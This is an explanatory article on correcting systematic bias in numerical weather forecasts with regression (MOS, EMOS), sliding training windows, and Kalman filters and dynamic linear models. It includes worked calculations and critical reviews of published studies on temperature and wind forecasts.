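# Dynamic linear models and Kalman filters for changing bias in weather forecasts

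## Forecast bias and how regression corrects it

Weather models make systematic errors at individual places. A model may forecast nights in one valley two degrees too warm throughout January, or wind at a coastal station too weak for most of the year. Statistical postprocessing corrects these errors with a formula, usually a regression, learned from past forecasts and the observations that followed them. Kalman filters and Bayesian dynamic linear models also correct these errors, but they treat the systematic error as changing over time and update their estimate of it with each new observation.

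A numerical weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. A computer then solves the equations of atmospheric physics forward in time, up to about two weeks ahead (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013, *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*). It does this on a grid of cells. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has cells about 9 km wide and 137 vertical levels. A forecast's lead time is the time between its start and the moment it is for.

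Because the starting state is never known exactly and the model simplifies the physics, forecasting centres run the model many times with slightly different starting states or model settings. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and the IFS ensemble has 51 members. The ensemble mean is usually more accurate than a single run, and the spread gives some idea of how uncertain the forecast is. However, most ensembles have too little spread, and their means are biased. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found both problems in wind-speed forecasts for more than 9,000 stations, from the IFS and from the machine-learning ensemble that ECMWF has run alongside it since July 2025.

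### Where the bias comes from and why it moves

The bias is the average of forecast minus observation, so a positive temperature bias means the forecasts are too warm on average. One cause is that a model gives each grid cell a single average elevation and a predominant vegetation (Gomes, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019, *Space-time calibration of wind speed forecasts from regional climate models*), while a weather station may stand on ground quite unlike that average. Air temperature falls by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a station 300 m below the model's terrain will tend to be about 2 °C warmer than its forecast.

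Height differences between the model and the stations, which a constant correction could fix, explain only part of the bias. In ECMWF's *Addressing near-surface forecast biases*, Sandu, Haiden and colleagues (2020) removed from a winter map of Europe the stations whose height differed from the model's by 100 m or more, along with most coastal ones. The remaining stations showed a clearer pattern of bias, with night-time forecasts mostly too cold south of 60° N and too warm in northern Scandinavia. This remaining bias comes largely from the model's simplified treatment of turbulent mixing near the ground, soil, vegetation, snow and cloud. Over the years, the random part of the IFS's near-surface errors shrank, while the systematic part changed little.

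These processes vary with the hour and the season, and so does the bias. The IFS has underestimated the daily swing of temperature over land, so its forecasts have been too warm at night and too cool in the afternoon. These errors partly cancel in a daily average, so a correction based on that average would be too small. Sandu and colleagues compared four-day forecasts of night-time temperature with measurements at Falkenberg, an observatory in Germany. The two agreed well in the winter of 2016–17, but in the summer of 2017 the forecast air near the ground was too warm and the forecast soil too cold. Newer maps in Haiden's *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (2026) show that the night-time bias still depends strongly on the season.

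Soil moisture and snow change less regularly. Wet ground limits daytime warming and nighttime cooling. According to ECMWF, the IFS can end up with too much moisture near the surface where no rain has fallen, because it adjusts soil moisture to fit humidity observations. The resulting temperature error can persist until the soil dries. Snow can produce a bias that lasts only a few weeks. Where a station lies well below the model's terrain, its snow may melt long before the model's does.

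Bias also depends on the weather and can jump overnight. Hewson (2026), in slides from ECMWF, described a night of extreme cold in France when forecasts only 12 to 24 hours ahead were 20 to 25 °C too warm. The causes included local features smaller than a grid cell, errors in fog and low cloud, and wind speeds in the IFS that rarely drop to zero. The average forecast error over the preceding days is a poor guide to such a large error if those days were windy.

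Upgrades to the forecast model also change its errors. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that errors in the ensemble's 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind speed fell by 10% after the changes to the IFS at the end of 2024. Another version followed in May 2026, with fundamental changes to the scheme for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers. ECMWF recalibrates its own rainfall postprocessing with every new version. An upgrade improves the forecasts, but it also immediately makes the record of past errors partly obsolete for anyone who uses that record to correct new forecasts.

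### MOS and EMOS

Glahn and Lowry introduced the standard correction, model output statistics (MOS), in 1972. In its simplest form MOS is a straight line that relates the observation $Y$ to the forecast $X$:

$$Y = a + bX + \varepsilon .$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ come from past pairs of forecasts and observations, and $\varepsilon$ is an error that averages to zero. If $b = 1$, the formula subtracts a constant bias of $-a$. Any other slope makes the estimated bias depend on the forecast, since $X - (a + bX) = (1-b)X - a$. A model that exaggerates both heat and cold would have a slope below 1. MOS can also use other predictors, such as forecast cloud or humidity, or the separate members of an ensemble.

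Ordinary MOS gives every forecast the same uncertainty. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, let the uncertainty vary with the spread of the ensemble. Their method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), predicts a normal distribution:

$$Y \sim \mathcal{N}\left(a + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_mX_m,\; c + dS^2\right).$$

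Here $X_1, \dots, X_m$ are the ensemble members, $S^2$ is their variance, and $c$ and $d$ are not negative. The mean corrects the bias and the variance corrects the width. The constant $c$ is the minimum variance, reached when all members give the same forecast, and $d$ sets how strongly the spread counts. If the members are interchangeable, they share one weight, and the mean becomes $a + b\bar{X}$, where $\bar{X}$ is the ensemble mean. The normal distribution suits temperature well, but wind speed cannot be negative, so Kocsis and Baran cut the distribution off at zero.

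In an invented example, the ensemble for tomorrow night has a mean of 10.0 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, so $S^2 = 2.25$. The coefficients fitted to past data are $a = -1.0$, $b = 0.95$, $c = 1.3$ and $d = 1.2$. The corrected mean is $-1.0 + 0.95 \times 10.0 = 8.5$ °C. The corrected variance is $1.3 + 1.2 \times 2.25 = 4.0$, which gives a standard deviation of 2.0 °C. A normal distribution with the ensemble's own mean and spread puts the central 90% of the probability between 7.5 and 12.5 °C, and the corrected distribution puts it between 5.2 and 11.8 °C. The chance of a temperature below 6.5 °C rises from 1% to 16%, which could matter to a fruit grower.

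### How to score a corrected forecast

Suppose the thermometer then reads 6.5 °C. The corrected mean missed by 2.0 °C and the raw mean by 3.5 °C. Over $n$ forecasts $x_i$ with observations $y_i$, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}.$$

The RMSE gives extra weight to large errors. Its square is the sum of the squared bias and the variance of the errors, so removing a constant bias can reduce the RMSE only to the standard deviation of the errors. A forecast with an RMSE of 3.0 °C and a bias of 1.5 °C still has an RMSE of 2.6 °C after that bias is removed completely. Improvements of several percent are therefore respectable in this field.

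Neither measure accounts for the forecast's stated uncertainty, but coverage does. Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a prediction interval, so for a 90% interval it should be close to 90%. The range of a five-member ensemble should contain four out of six observations, or 66.7%. In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005), the range of one such ensemble contained only 29% of the observed temperatures. Very wide intervals can easily achieve high coverage, so studies also report the average width.

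The interval score joins the two. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The score of a forecast interval is its width, plus a large penalty if the observation $y$ lies outside it. Lower scores are better. In the example, the corrected 90% interval contains the observation, so its score is its width, 6.6. The uncorrected interval is narrower, at 4.9, but the observation lies 1.03 °C below it. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty is 20 times that distance, which brings the score to 25.6.

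The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no greater than $z$, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\right)^2 dz ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation. The score has the unit of the weather variable, lower values are better, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ there is no need to integrate:

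$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\left(2\Phi(z)-1\right) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

with $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ the distribution function and density of the standard normal. The corrected forecast in the example scores 1.2 °C and the uncorrected one 2.7 °C.

Gneiting and colleagues also used the CRPS to fit EMOS, choosing the coefficients that minimise its average over the training data rather than those that make the data most probable (maximum likelihood). For temperature, this narrowed the average 66.7% interval from 5.9 to 5.4 °C and reduced its coverage from 72.7% to 68.6%, closer to the nominal value.

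### How many days to learn from

All these coefficients depend on the training data, which usually come from a sliding window: each day the regression uses the most recent $n$ days for which forecasts and observations are available. A short window lets the coefficients follow changes in the bias quickly but makes them noisy, while a long window steadies them but mixes different conditions, such as those of a snow-covered March and May. The slope $b$ is hardest to estimate from a short window, because a month of settled weather may contain only a narrow range of temperatures.

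A simplified calculation gives an idea of the sizes involved. Let the correction be just the average error of the last $n$ days at one station. Let the daily errors scatter around the true bias independently, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2.5 °C, and let the bias drift by $\delta = 0.02$ °C a day, or 1.8 °C in three months. The scatter contributes a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ to the estimate. The drift makes the estimate lag, since the data are on average $(n+1)/2$ days old. The expected squared error of the estimated bias is then

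$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \delta^2\left(\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

Its square root is 0.80 °C for a 10-day window and 1.04 °C for a 100-day window. The minimum, 0.55 °C, is at 31 days, but windows of 25 and 40 days are hardly worse, at 0.56 and 0.57 °C. The best length is roughly $(2\sigma^2/\delta^2)^{1/3}$, so it depends on how fast the bias drifts, and with a quarter of the drift it would be 79 days. If a model upgrade suddenly shifts the bias by 1 °C, a 30-day window leaves two thirds of the shift uncorrected ten days later. Real errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so each extra day adds less information than this calculation assumes.

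The two papers from 2005 chose the length of the training window by testing different lengths. Both used 48-hour forecasts from the first half of 2000, produced by the University of Washington's ensemble for the Pacific Northwest, which consisted of five runs of one regional model from different starting states. Gneiting and colleagues applied EMOS to sea level pressure with every window length from 19 to 62 days and scored the results on the same 39 days between late April and the end of June. The MAE and RMSE fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about level up to 45 days and then rose slowly, which the team attributed to seasonal changes in the bias. Windows under 30 days also gave prediction intervals that were too narrow. The team chose 40 days and found that it worked well for temperature too.

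Raftery and colleagues tested windows of 10 to 60 days, in five-day steps, for temperature forecasts. Their method, Bayesian model averaging, places a normal distribution around each member's bias-corrected forecast and takes a weighted average of these distributions. The 90% intervals reached the correct coverage at 25 days. The RMSE and CRPS improved markedly up to that length and changed little beyond it, so they chose 25 days. They wrote that other variables, lead times, seasons and regions would probably need different lengths, and that "a good automatic way" of choosing the length would be useful.

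These window lengths have since become something of a convention. The ensemble did not run every day, and the windows count only days with data. A training set of 40 forecasts for the end of June 2000 reached back to 15 April, about two and a half calendar months, and one 25-day set ran from 16 April to 9 June. Both studies pooled data from all stations, so even a short window held many observations, but a single set of coefficients cannot remove a bias peculiar to one valley. Both covered little more than one spring and reported their main results on the same days they had used to choose the window. This reuse is less serious than it sounds, because results varied little among window lengths near the best one.

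Some coefficients remained unsteady even with a 40-day window. For 25 May 2000, Gneiting and colleagues estimated $d$ as practically zero, as if the ensemble's spread carried no information. The correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared forecast error was only 0.11 within that window, compared with 0.33 over the whole half-year.

Training windows like these are still in routine use. In *COBASE*, Flos, François and colleagues (2025) fitted EMOS to the previous 30 days of temperature data from Austria and the Netherlands. Their Dutch data spanned several upgrades to the forecast model, including a change from 18 km to 9 km cells in 2023, and they relied on the moving window to reduce the effect. Kocsis and Baran needed 60 days because a 30-day window made their models unstable at lead times beyond ten days. They fitted each station separately, which captures local bias but leaves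 far less data per day. *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (2025) describes the same trade-off between sensitivity to short-term fluctuations and stable coefficients found in the 2005 papers.

The alternative is a static training period, a block of past data with fixed dates, usually several years long. Machine-learning methods generally need one because they have so many parameters to estimate. A static period bases the coefficients on much more data, which can cover every season, but they do not change until someone refits the model. A "fixed-window" regression uses a sliding window of fixed length, not a static training period.

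Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, used both fixed and rolling training periods on the same problem. They trained some neural networks once, on data from 2017, and applied them throughout 2018. They also trained a new, smaller network for each day of 2018 on the latest 40 days. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, trained EMOS on rolling windows of 30 and 450 days and neural networks on a rolling window of 3,283 days, or about nine years. A single new day hardly changes a window that long, so in practice it can be close to a fixed training period.

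A sliding window gives full weight to a forecast from $n$ days ago and none to the one before it, and its length stays the same whether the bias is steady or changing. To address this weakness, and the request by Raftery and colleagues for an automatic choice of window length, Gomes and colleagues proposed Kalman filters and Bayesian dynamic models as natural alternatives. These models include an equation for how the bias changes. They do not remove the dilemma entirely, because the rate at which the estimate may change must still be set, by hand or automatically. A regression refitted every morning also adapts, so a fair test of whether it helps to model the change in bias explicitly is a comparison with a well-chosen window, not with the uncorrected forecast.

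## A Kalman filter for temperature at one station

In 2002 Galanis and Anadranistakis published one of the simplest Kalman filters for weather forecasts. It corrects forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature at stations in Greece, and each series of forecasts has only one unknown, its current bias. *A Bayesian Kalman Filter approach in correcting near surface temperature forecasts* (Raphael, 2010) sets out the equations.

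### A bias that moves in random steps

Let $d_t$ be the error on day $t$, forecast minus observation, and let $\theta_t$ be the bias on that day. The model has two equations:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, W),$$
$$d_t = \theta_t + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, V).$$

The first equation is a random walk. Each day the bias takes a step of random size and direction, and the variance $W$ sets how large these steps tend to be. In the second equation the day's error equals the bias plus noise of variance $V$. This noise stands for errors that do not recur, such as a front that arrives three hours late. A random walk contains no season and no normal value to which the bias returns, so it implies only that tomorrow's bias will probably be close to today's. (Galanis and Anadranistakis define the error with the opposite sign and add their estimate to the forecast.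 With the sign used here, the correction subtracts it.)

Suppose that after day $t-1$ the estimate of the bias is $m_{t-1}$, with variance $C_{t-1}$. The next step averages zero, so the best prediction for day $t$ is still $m_{t-1}$, but it is less certain:

$$R_t = C_{t-1} + W .$$

The observation for day $t$ then reveals the error $d_t$. The difference $d_t - m_{t-1}$ is the surprise, the part of the error that the old estimate did not predict. The filter adds a share of it, the gain $K_t$, to the estimate:

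$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t\,(d_t - m_{t-1}).$$

A short calculation gives the best gain. The new estimate is a weighted average, $(1-K_t)\,m_{t-1} + K_t\,d_t$. The old estimate differs from the true bias by an amount with variance $R_t$, and the new error differs from it by an amount with variance $V$. These two differences are independent, so the variance of the average is

$$C_t = (1-K_t)^2 R_t + K_t^2 V .$$

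Setting its derivative with respect to $K_t$ to zero gives

$$K_t = \frac{R_t}{R_t + V}, \qquad C_t = (1-K_t)\,R_t .$$

The gain is large when the old estimate is uncertain and small when the daily errors are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, Bayes's theorem gives the same formulas, and the distribution of the bias given the errors so far is normal with mean $m_t$ and variance $C_t$.

### Three days by hand

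Let $V = 4$ and $W = 1$ (in °C²), and let the filter start from a mean of 0 and a variance of 3. On the first three days the forecast is too warm by 2, 1 and 3 °C.

| Day | Error $d_t$ | Variance before, $R_t$ | Gain $K_t$ | Surprise | Estimate $m_t$ | Variance after, $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.71 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.62 |

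On the first day the variance rises from 3 to 4, the gain is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.50, and the estimate moves from 0 to 1.0 °C, halfway to the observed error of 2 °C. The second error equals the estimate, so the estimate stays at 1.0 °C, but its variance still falls. On the third day the error exceeds the estimate by 2 °C, and the filter adds 40% of this difference, raising the estimate to 1.8 °C. If the forecast for the fourth day is 12.0 °C, the corrected forecast is 10.2 °C. Its variance is the sum of 1.62 for the estimate, 1 for the next step of the bias and 4 for the noise, so its standard deviation is 2.6 °C.

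The third estimate expands to 0.40 × 3 + 0.26 × 1 + 0.17 × 2, plus 0.17 times the starting value of zero. The weights fall gradually with age, unlike those of a sliding window. If $V$ and $W$ stay fixed, the gain soon settles at 0.39 here, and the filter becomes a decaying average.

The gains and variances in the table do not depend on the errors. Errors of 20, 10 and 30 °C would have produced the same gains and the same final variance of 1.62. A filter with fixed $V$ and $W$ therefore cannot adapt faster, or widen its prediction intervals, after a run of errors far from its predictions.

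Most biases also change more slowly than these round numbers imply. With steps of 1 °C a day, the bias would typically be more than 5 °C from its starting point within a month. With $W = 0.04$, or steps of about 0.2 °C, it typically moves 1.9 °C in three months. If the daily scatter is 2.5 °C, as in the earlier calculation for sliding windows, then $V = 6.25$ and the gain settles at 0.077. The estimate of the next day's bias then has a root-mean-square error of 0.72 °C.

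How well would an ordinary sliding average follow the same bias? Over $n$ days its mean squared miss is

$$\frac{V}{n} + W\,\frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n} .$$

The best window length is 22 days, which gives an error of 0.77 °C in the estimated bias. Noise contributes far more to the forecast error than the error in either bias estimate, so the corrected forecasts have nearly the same RMSE, 2.60 °C with the filter and 2.62 °C with the window. The filter's advantage is less than 1%, even though the bias here behaves exactly as the filter assumes. The difference is somewhat larger after a sudden shift of 1 °C in the bias. Ten days later, 45% of the shift remains uncorrected with the filter and 55% with the window.

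The case for the filter therefore rests mainly on its other properties. It can start from a rough guess and correct forecasts after a single day, and it gives a variance with each estimate. It also handles gaps in the data. On a day without an observation, the filter skips the update, the variance grows by $W$, and the next observation gets a little more weight.

### The delay at longer lead times

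A forecast for $h$ days ahead needs the bias $h$ days from now. The random walk offers no reason to expect a move in either direction, so the correction stays at $m_t$, but each day adds another step of variance $W$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta_{t+h}) = C_t + hW .$$

In the example worked by hand, the variance of the predicted bias is 2.62 one day ahead and 6.62 five days ahead. With the more slowly changing bias ($W = 0.04$, $V = 6.25$), it rises only from 0.52 to 0.68. The noise also tends to be larger at longer lead times, which lowers the gain, and the bias may differ between lead times. A forecaster would therefore normally run a separate filter for each lead time.

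The delay matters most after a model upgrade. The first five-day forecast from the new version cannot be verified until five days later, so until then the five-day filter has only errors from the old version, and no choice of gain can help. After that, the filter adapts at a rate set by its gain. Consecutive five-day forecasts also tend to share errors, because they often mispredict the same weather system. This violates the assumption of independent noise, and the filter may then attribute one long spell of badly forecast weather to a change in the bias.

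### Choosing V and W

Raphael considers estimating $V$ and $W$ one of the most serious difficulties of the method. The correction depends only on their ratio, since doubling $V$, $W$ and the starting variance leaves every gain unchanged. Raphael's own version of the filter therefore fixes the ratio $\kappa = W/V$ and treats $V$ as unknown, with an inverse gamma distribution (a common choice for an unknown variance). The bias then has a Student's $t$ distribution, whose heavier tails allow for the uncertainty about $V$. Raphael estimates $\kappa$ from the distribution that the model predicts for new errors. Bayesian dynamic models often use a discount factor instead of $W$.

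A wrong ratio increases the error of the corrected forecast modestly and has a larger effect on the coverage of the prediction intervals. Suppose the true values are $V = 4$ and $W = 1$. With the right ratio, the corrected forecast for the next day has an RMSE of 2.56 °C. If the filter uses a $W$ ten times too small, the gain settles at 0.15, the correction lags behind the bias, and the RMSE rises to 2.83 °C. If $W$ is ten times too large, the gain is 0.77, the correction follows the noise, and the RMSE is 2.75 °C. Prediction intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contain 79% of the observations when $W$ is too small and 99% when it is too large.

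With a gain of 1, the maximum, the correction equals the latest error. If the forecast has no bias, subtracting yesterday's error doubles the error variance and raises the RMSE by 41%, so a badly tuned filter can make a good forecast worse.

Galanis and Anadranistakis estimate both variances from the last seven days. $W$ is the sample variance of the seven latest changes in the estimate, $m_t - m_{t-1}$, and $V$ is the sample variance of the seven latest remainders, $d_t - m_t$. The variance estimates therefore use a sliding window, which the recursion had made unnecessary for estimating the bias. Seven values are very few for estimating a variance. Even if they were independent and normally distributed, one estimate in ten would be either below 0.27 times or above 2.1 times the true variance.

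A less obvious problem follows from the update equation. If the surprise is $s_t$, the change in the estimate is $K_t s_t$ and the remainder is $(1-K_t)s_t$. When the gain has been constant for a week, the ratio of the two sample variances is therefore

$$\frac{\widehat{W}}{\widehat{V}} = \frac{K^2}{(1-K)^2},$$

whatever the errors were. For a gain of 0.39 this ratio is 0.41, although the ratio that produces such a gain is 0.25. A filter run with 0.41 settles at a gain of 0.47, which in turn yields a still higher ratio. Applied literally, the rule tends to push the gain towards 1.

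This may help to explain a result from Galanis, Louka and colleagues (2006) in *Applications of Kalman filters based on non-linear functions to numerical weather predictions*. They applied the same rule for a year, using 3, 7, 15 or 30 days of data, and no other length did significantly better than seven days. They kept seven days because the filter then adapts quickly and needs little storage.

In principle, the ratio can be calculated from the errors themselves. The daily change in the error is $w_t + v_t - v_{t-1}$, which has variance $W + 2V$, and two successive changes have covariance $-V$, so together these give both variances. With $V = 6.25$ and $W = 0.04$, however, the variance of the changes is 12.54, and $W$ is what remains after subtracting 12.50. Estimating such a small difference accurately would require a very long record. Using data from Iceland, Crochet (2004), in *Adaptive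 Kalman filtering of 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind-speed forecasts*, added two algorithms that re-estimate the noise at every location and time step, partly to obtain reliable prediction intervals. A simpler approach is to try several values of $W$ on past data. A coarse search is enough, since even a tenfold mistake makes the results only 7 to 10% worse in the example above.

### Several hours and changing weather

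A single number cannot describe a bias that differs between night and afternoon or between clear and cloudy days. The remedy is to make $\theta_t$ a vector, with a vector $F_t$ of known values that links it to the error:

$$d_t = F_t^{\top}\theta_t + v_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + w_t .$$

$W$, $C_t$ and $R_t$ are now matrices, and the recursion keeps its form:

$$R_t = C_{t-1} + W, \qquad K_t = \frac{R_t F_t}{F_t^{\top}R_t F_t + V},$$
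$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t\,(d_t - F_t^{\top}m_{t-1}), \qquad C_t = R_t - K_t F_t^{\top}R_t .$$

The Norwegian Meteorological Institute put a filter of this kind into operation in 1992, and Homleid described it in 1995. Its state is eight biases, one for every third hour of the day. The off-diagonal elements of $W$ correlate changes in the biases at different hours, so each observation also updates the estimates for other hours. Suppose the biases at 12 and 15 UTC each have variance 3, their covariance is 2, and $V = 4$. If the error at 12 UTC is 2 °C larger than expected, the estimate for 12 UTC rises by 2 × 3/7 = 0.86 °C and the one for 15 UTC by 2 × 2/7 = 0.57 °C, before the 15 UTC observation arrives.

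*Weather dependent statistical adaption of 2 meter temperature forecasts using regression methods* (2004), a report from the institute, describes how this filter performed. It worked well in settled weather, with monthly mean errors close to zero. Its largest errors came at inland stations in winter. During a long cold spell the forecasts were too warm, and the filter adapted by lowering them a lot. When milder air arrived, it kept lowering them even though they were no longer too warm. The institute added an ad hoc rule that returned the corrections to values near the monthly mean error if the forecast temperature rose by more than 5 °C in 24 hours.

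A more general solution is to filter regression coefficients. With $F_t = (1, x_t)^{\top}$, where $x_t$ is the forecast minus its seasonal normal, the bias is a straight line in $x_t$, and the filter tracks its intercept and slope. Suppose their variances are 1 and 0.01, their covariance is zero, and $V = 4$. On a day with a forecast 10 °C above normal and a surprise of 3 °C, the intercept rises by 0.5 and the slope by 0.05. This raises the correction by 1.0 °C for another such day, but by only 0.5 °C for a normal day. The same surprise on a normal day would raise the intercept by 0.6 and leave the slope unchanged, because only forecasts that differ from normal provide information about the slope.

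The institute used three predictors for such a filter: the forecast temperature, and the humidity and wind speed at the 850 hPa pressure level, roughly 1.5 km up. Dry air and light winds there often accompany the clear, calm nights on which the institute's forecasts were too warm. The tests compared four values of $W$, each a tenth of the one before. The step variances for the intercept were 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and those for the weather coefficients were much smaller. An intercept variance of 0.01 gave slightly better summary results than the others. With 0.001, the filter responded too slowly and left a cold bias at Bardufoss, an inland station in northern Norway, in the winter of 2000. The smallest value made the corrections far too smooth.

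The institute also compared its operational filter with ordinary regressions on similar predictors, trained on data from other years. The filter generally had the smaller mean error, and the regressions had the smaller standard deviation of errors. This is expected from their designs, since the filter follows the recent level of the bias and the regressions capture its dependence on the weather. On ECMWF forecasts, which had stable error characteristics, the filter with regression coefficients did about as well as the regressions.

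The institute's regional model, Hirlam, was less stable. In March 2002, for example, it received a new cloud scheme that predicted too much cloud at many places where the old one had predicted too little. Across 37 Norwegian stations, the filter with regression coefficients corrected Hirlam forecasts significantly better than the operational filter did, although the simpler filter was often slightly better on the coast.

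The extra predictors add a risk because they make the correction depend on the model's weather forecast. On 26 February 2001 the new filter improved the forecasts for Bardufoss for four days. On the fifth day the temperature rose much more than the model had predicted, and the corrected forecast was much too cold. Such errors were fairly frequent when the model wrongly predicted how the weather would develop. Kovačić's *ALARO at 4 km forecast post processing using Kalman filter* describes a similar filter for single stations in Croatia, which also updates the coefficients of several forecast predictors.

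### Tests in Portugal, Spain and Crete

Libonati, Trigo and DaCamara (2008), in *Correction of 2 m-temperature forecasts using Kalman Filtering technique*, applied a Kalman filter to ECMWF forecasts for 12 stations in Portugal. The test year, 2003, included one of Europe's most severe heat waves. The bias varied considerably with place, hour and season, but the filter brought it close to zero at each station and reduced the RMSE by 10% to more than 70%.

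The range is wide because the stations had very different amounts of error to remove. A 70% reduction leaves only 9% of the mean squared error, so more than nine tenths of it was predictable from past errors. Errors like these usually have a large persistent part, and a simple average might have removed much of it. The comparison was with uncorrected forecasts, so the figures do not measure how much the filter's ability to adapt contributed.

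Galanis and colleagues tested filters at two wind-farm sites, Alaiz in northern Spain in December 2003 and Rokas in Crete from March to May of that year. The forecasts came from SKIRON, a regional model run at the University of Athens, with lead times of one to five days. The bias was a polynomial in the forecast value $x_t$:

$$d_t = a_{0,t} + a_{1,t}x_t + a_{2,t}x_t^2 + \dots + v_t .$$

The curve is nonlinear in the forecast but linear in the coefficients, so the Kalman equations still apply, with $F_t = (1, x_t, x_t^2, \dots)^{\top}$. With only the first coefficient, the filter reduces to the 2002 version. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over the five lead times.

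| | Uncorrected | Constant | Straight line | Quadratic | Ten coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Alaiz (°C) | 3.16 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.72 |
| Temperature, Rokas (°C) | 1.82 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 5.61 |
| Wind speed, Alaiz (m/s) | 3.12 | 3.02 | 2.89 | 2.95 | 4.65 |
| Wind speed, Rokas (m/s) | 3.54 | 2.13 | 2.08 | 2.15 | 6.30 |

At Alaiz the temperature forecasts were 2.7 °C too warm on average, so almost any correction would have helped. At Rokas the average bias was only 0.4 °C. Removing that constant could have done little, so the improvement from 1.82 to 1.42 °C probably came from following changes in the bias. The further drop to 0.94 °C with a straight line suggests that the bias also depended on the temperature itself. The slope added little for wind, and no version improved the wind forecasts much at Alaiz, where the average wind bias was smaller than at Rokas.

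Higher powers made the filter unstable. At 20 °C the ninth power of the forecast is about 500 billion, so a tiny error in its coefficient ruins the correction. Galanis and colleagues found many coefficients above 100 in filters with polynomials above the fifth degree. They recommended two to four coefficients and chose three, the quadratic, for a further test over all of 2003. However, the straight line had the lowest mean absolute error in all four rows of the table.

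The filtered errors grew little with lead time. With the constant correction, the mean absolute temperature error at Rokas was 1.34 °C one day ahead and 1.49 °C five days ahead, while the uncorrected error rose from 1.62 to 2.12 °C. These figures are consistent with a slowly changing bias, for which the added variance $hW$ is small. Galanis and colleagues do not state whether the five-day filter used only the errors available when the forecast started. They also did not compare the filters with a sliding-window regression.

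### A neural network that adjusts the variances

Donas, Galanis and colleagues (2025) report much poorer results for a plain Kalman filter in *A Modified Kalman Filter Based on Radial Basis Function Neural Networks*. They corrected hourly temperature and wind forecasts for two stations near Thessaloniki, one on a university campus and one in the Axios river delta. The forecasts came from Weather Research and Forecasting, a widely used regional model, with grid cells of 5 km and about 1.7 km.

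Their plain filter is the quadratic one, with $V$ fixed at 4 and the step variance of each of the three coefficients fixed at 1. In the hybrid, two small neural networks adjust the variances at every hourly step. One changes $V$ using the error left after the update and the current uncertainty of the coefficients, and the other changes $W$ using the gain and the surprise. The filter then recalculates the gain and updates the coefficients again. The table gives the RMSE for the seven combinations of station, variable and grid the team tested.

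| | Uncorrected | Plain filter | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, campus, 5 km (°C) | 3.19 | 3.62 | 1.58 |
| Temperature, delta, 5 km (°C) | 4.05 | 9.29 | 3.06 |
| Temperature, delta, 1.7 km (°C) | 4.89 | 5.30 | 2.69 |
| Wind speed, campus, 5 km (m/s) | 2.43 | 1.65 | 1.44 |
| Wind speed, campus, 1.7 km (m/s) | 6.36 | 3.59 | 3.07 |
| Wind speed, delta, 5 km (m/s) | 1.64 | 2.29 | 1.06 |
| Wind speed, delta, 1.7 km (m/s) | 1.49 | 2.82 | 1.09 |

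The plain filter raised the RMSE in five of the seven cases, and the hybrid lowered it in all of them. Donas and colleagues attribute the difference to the plain filter's fixed variances, which cannot adjust to changing conditions.

The test is too small to establish that. For each case the team trained the filters on 375 to 600 hourly values, then held the coefficients fixed and corrected the next 18 hours. They repeated this in three time windows, or two in one case. According to the published algorithm, each window starts one hour after the previous one, so the test periods overlap almost completely and each row of the table is based on about 20 different hours. The team also chose the length of the training data separately for each case after a series of trials.

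The plain filter was also a weak baseline. Its step variance of 1 applies to every hour, so over the 18 hours of the test the variance of the constant term alone grows by 18, while the noise variance is 4. If the bias moved that fast, coefficients from the end of the training period would be little use by the end of the test. Donas and colleagues chose these values after sensitivity tests, but a filter with such a large $W$ follows the last few hours of training closely, and a quadratic fitted to a few hours of the night can be badly wrong the next afternoon.

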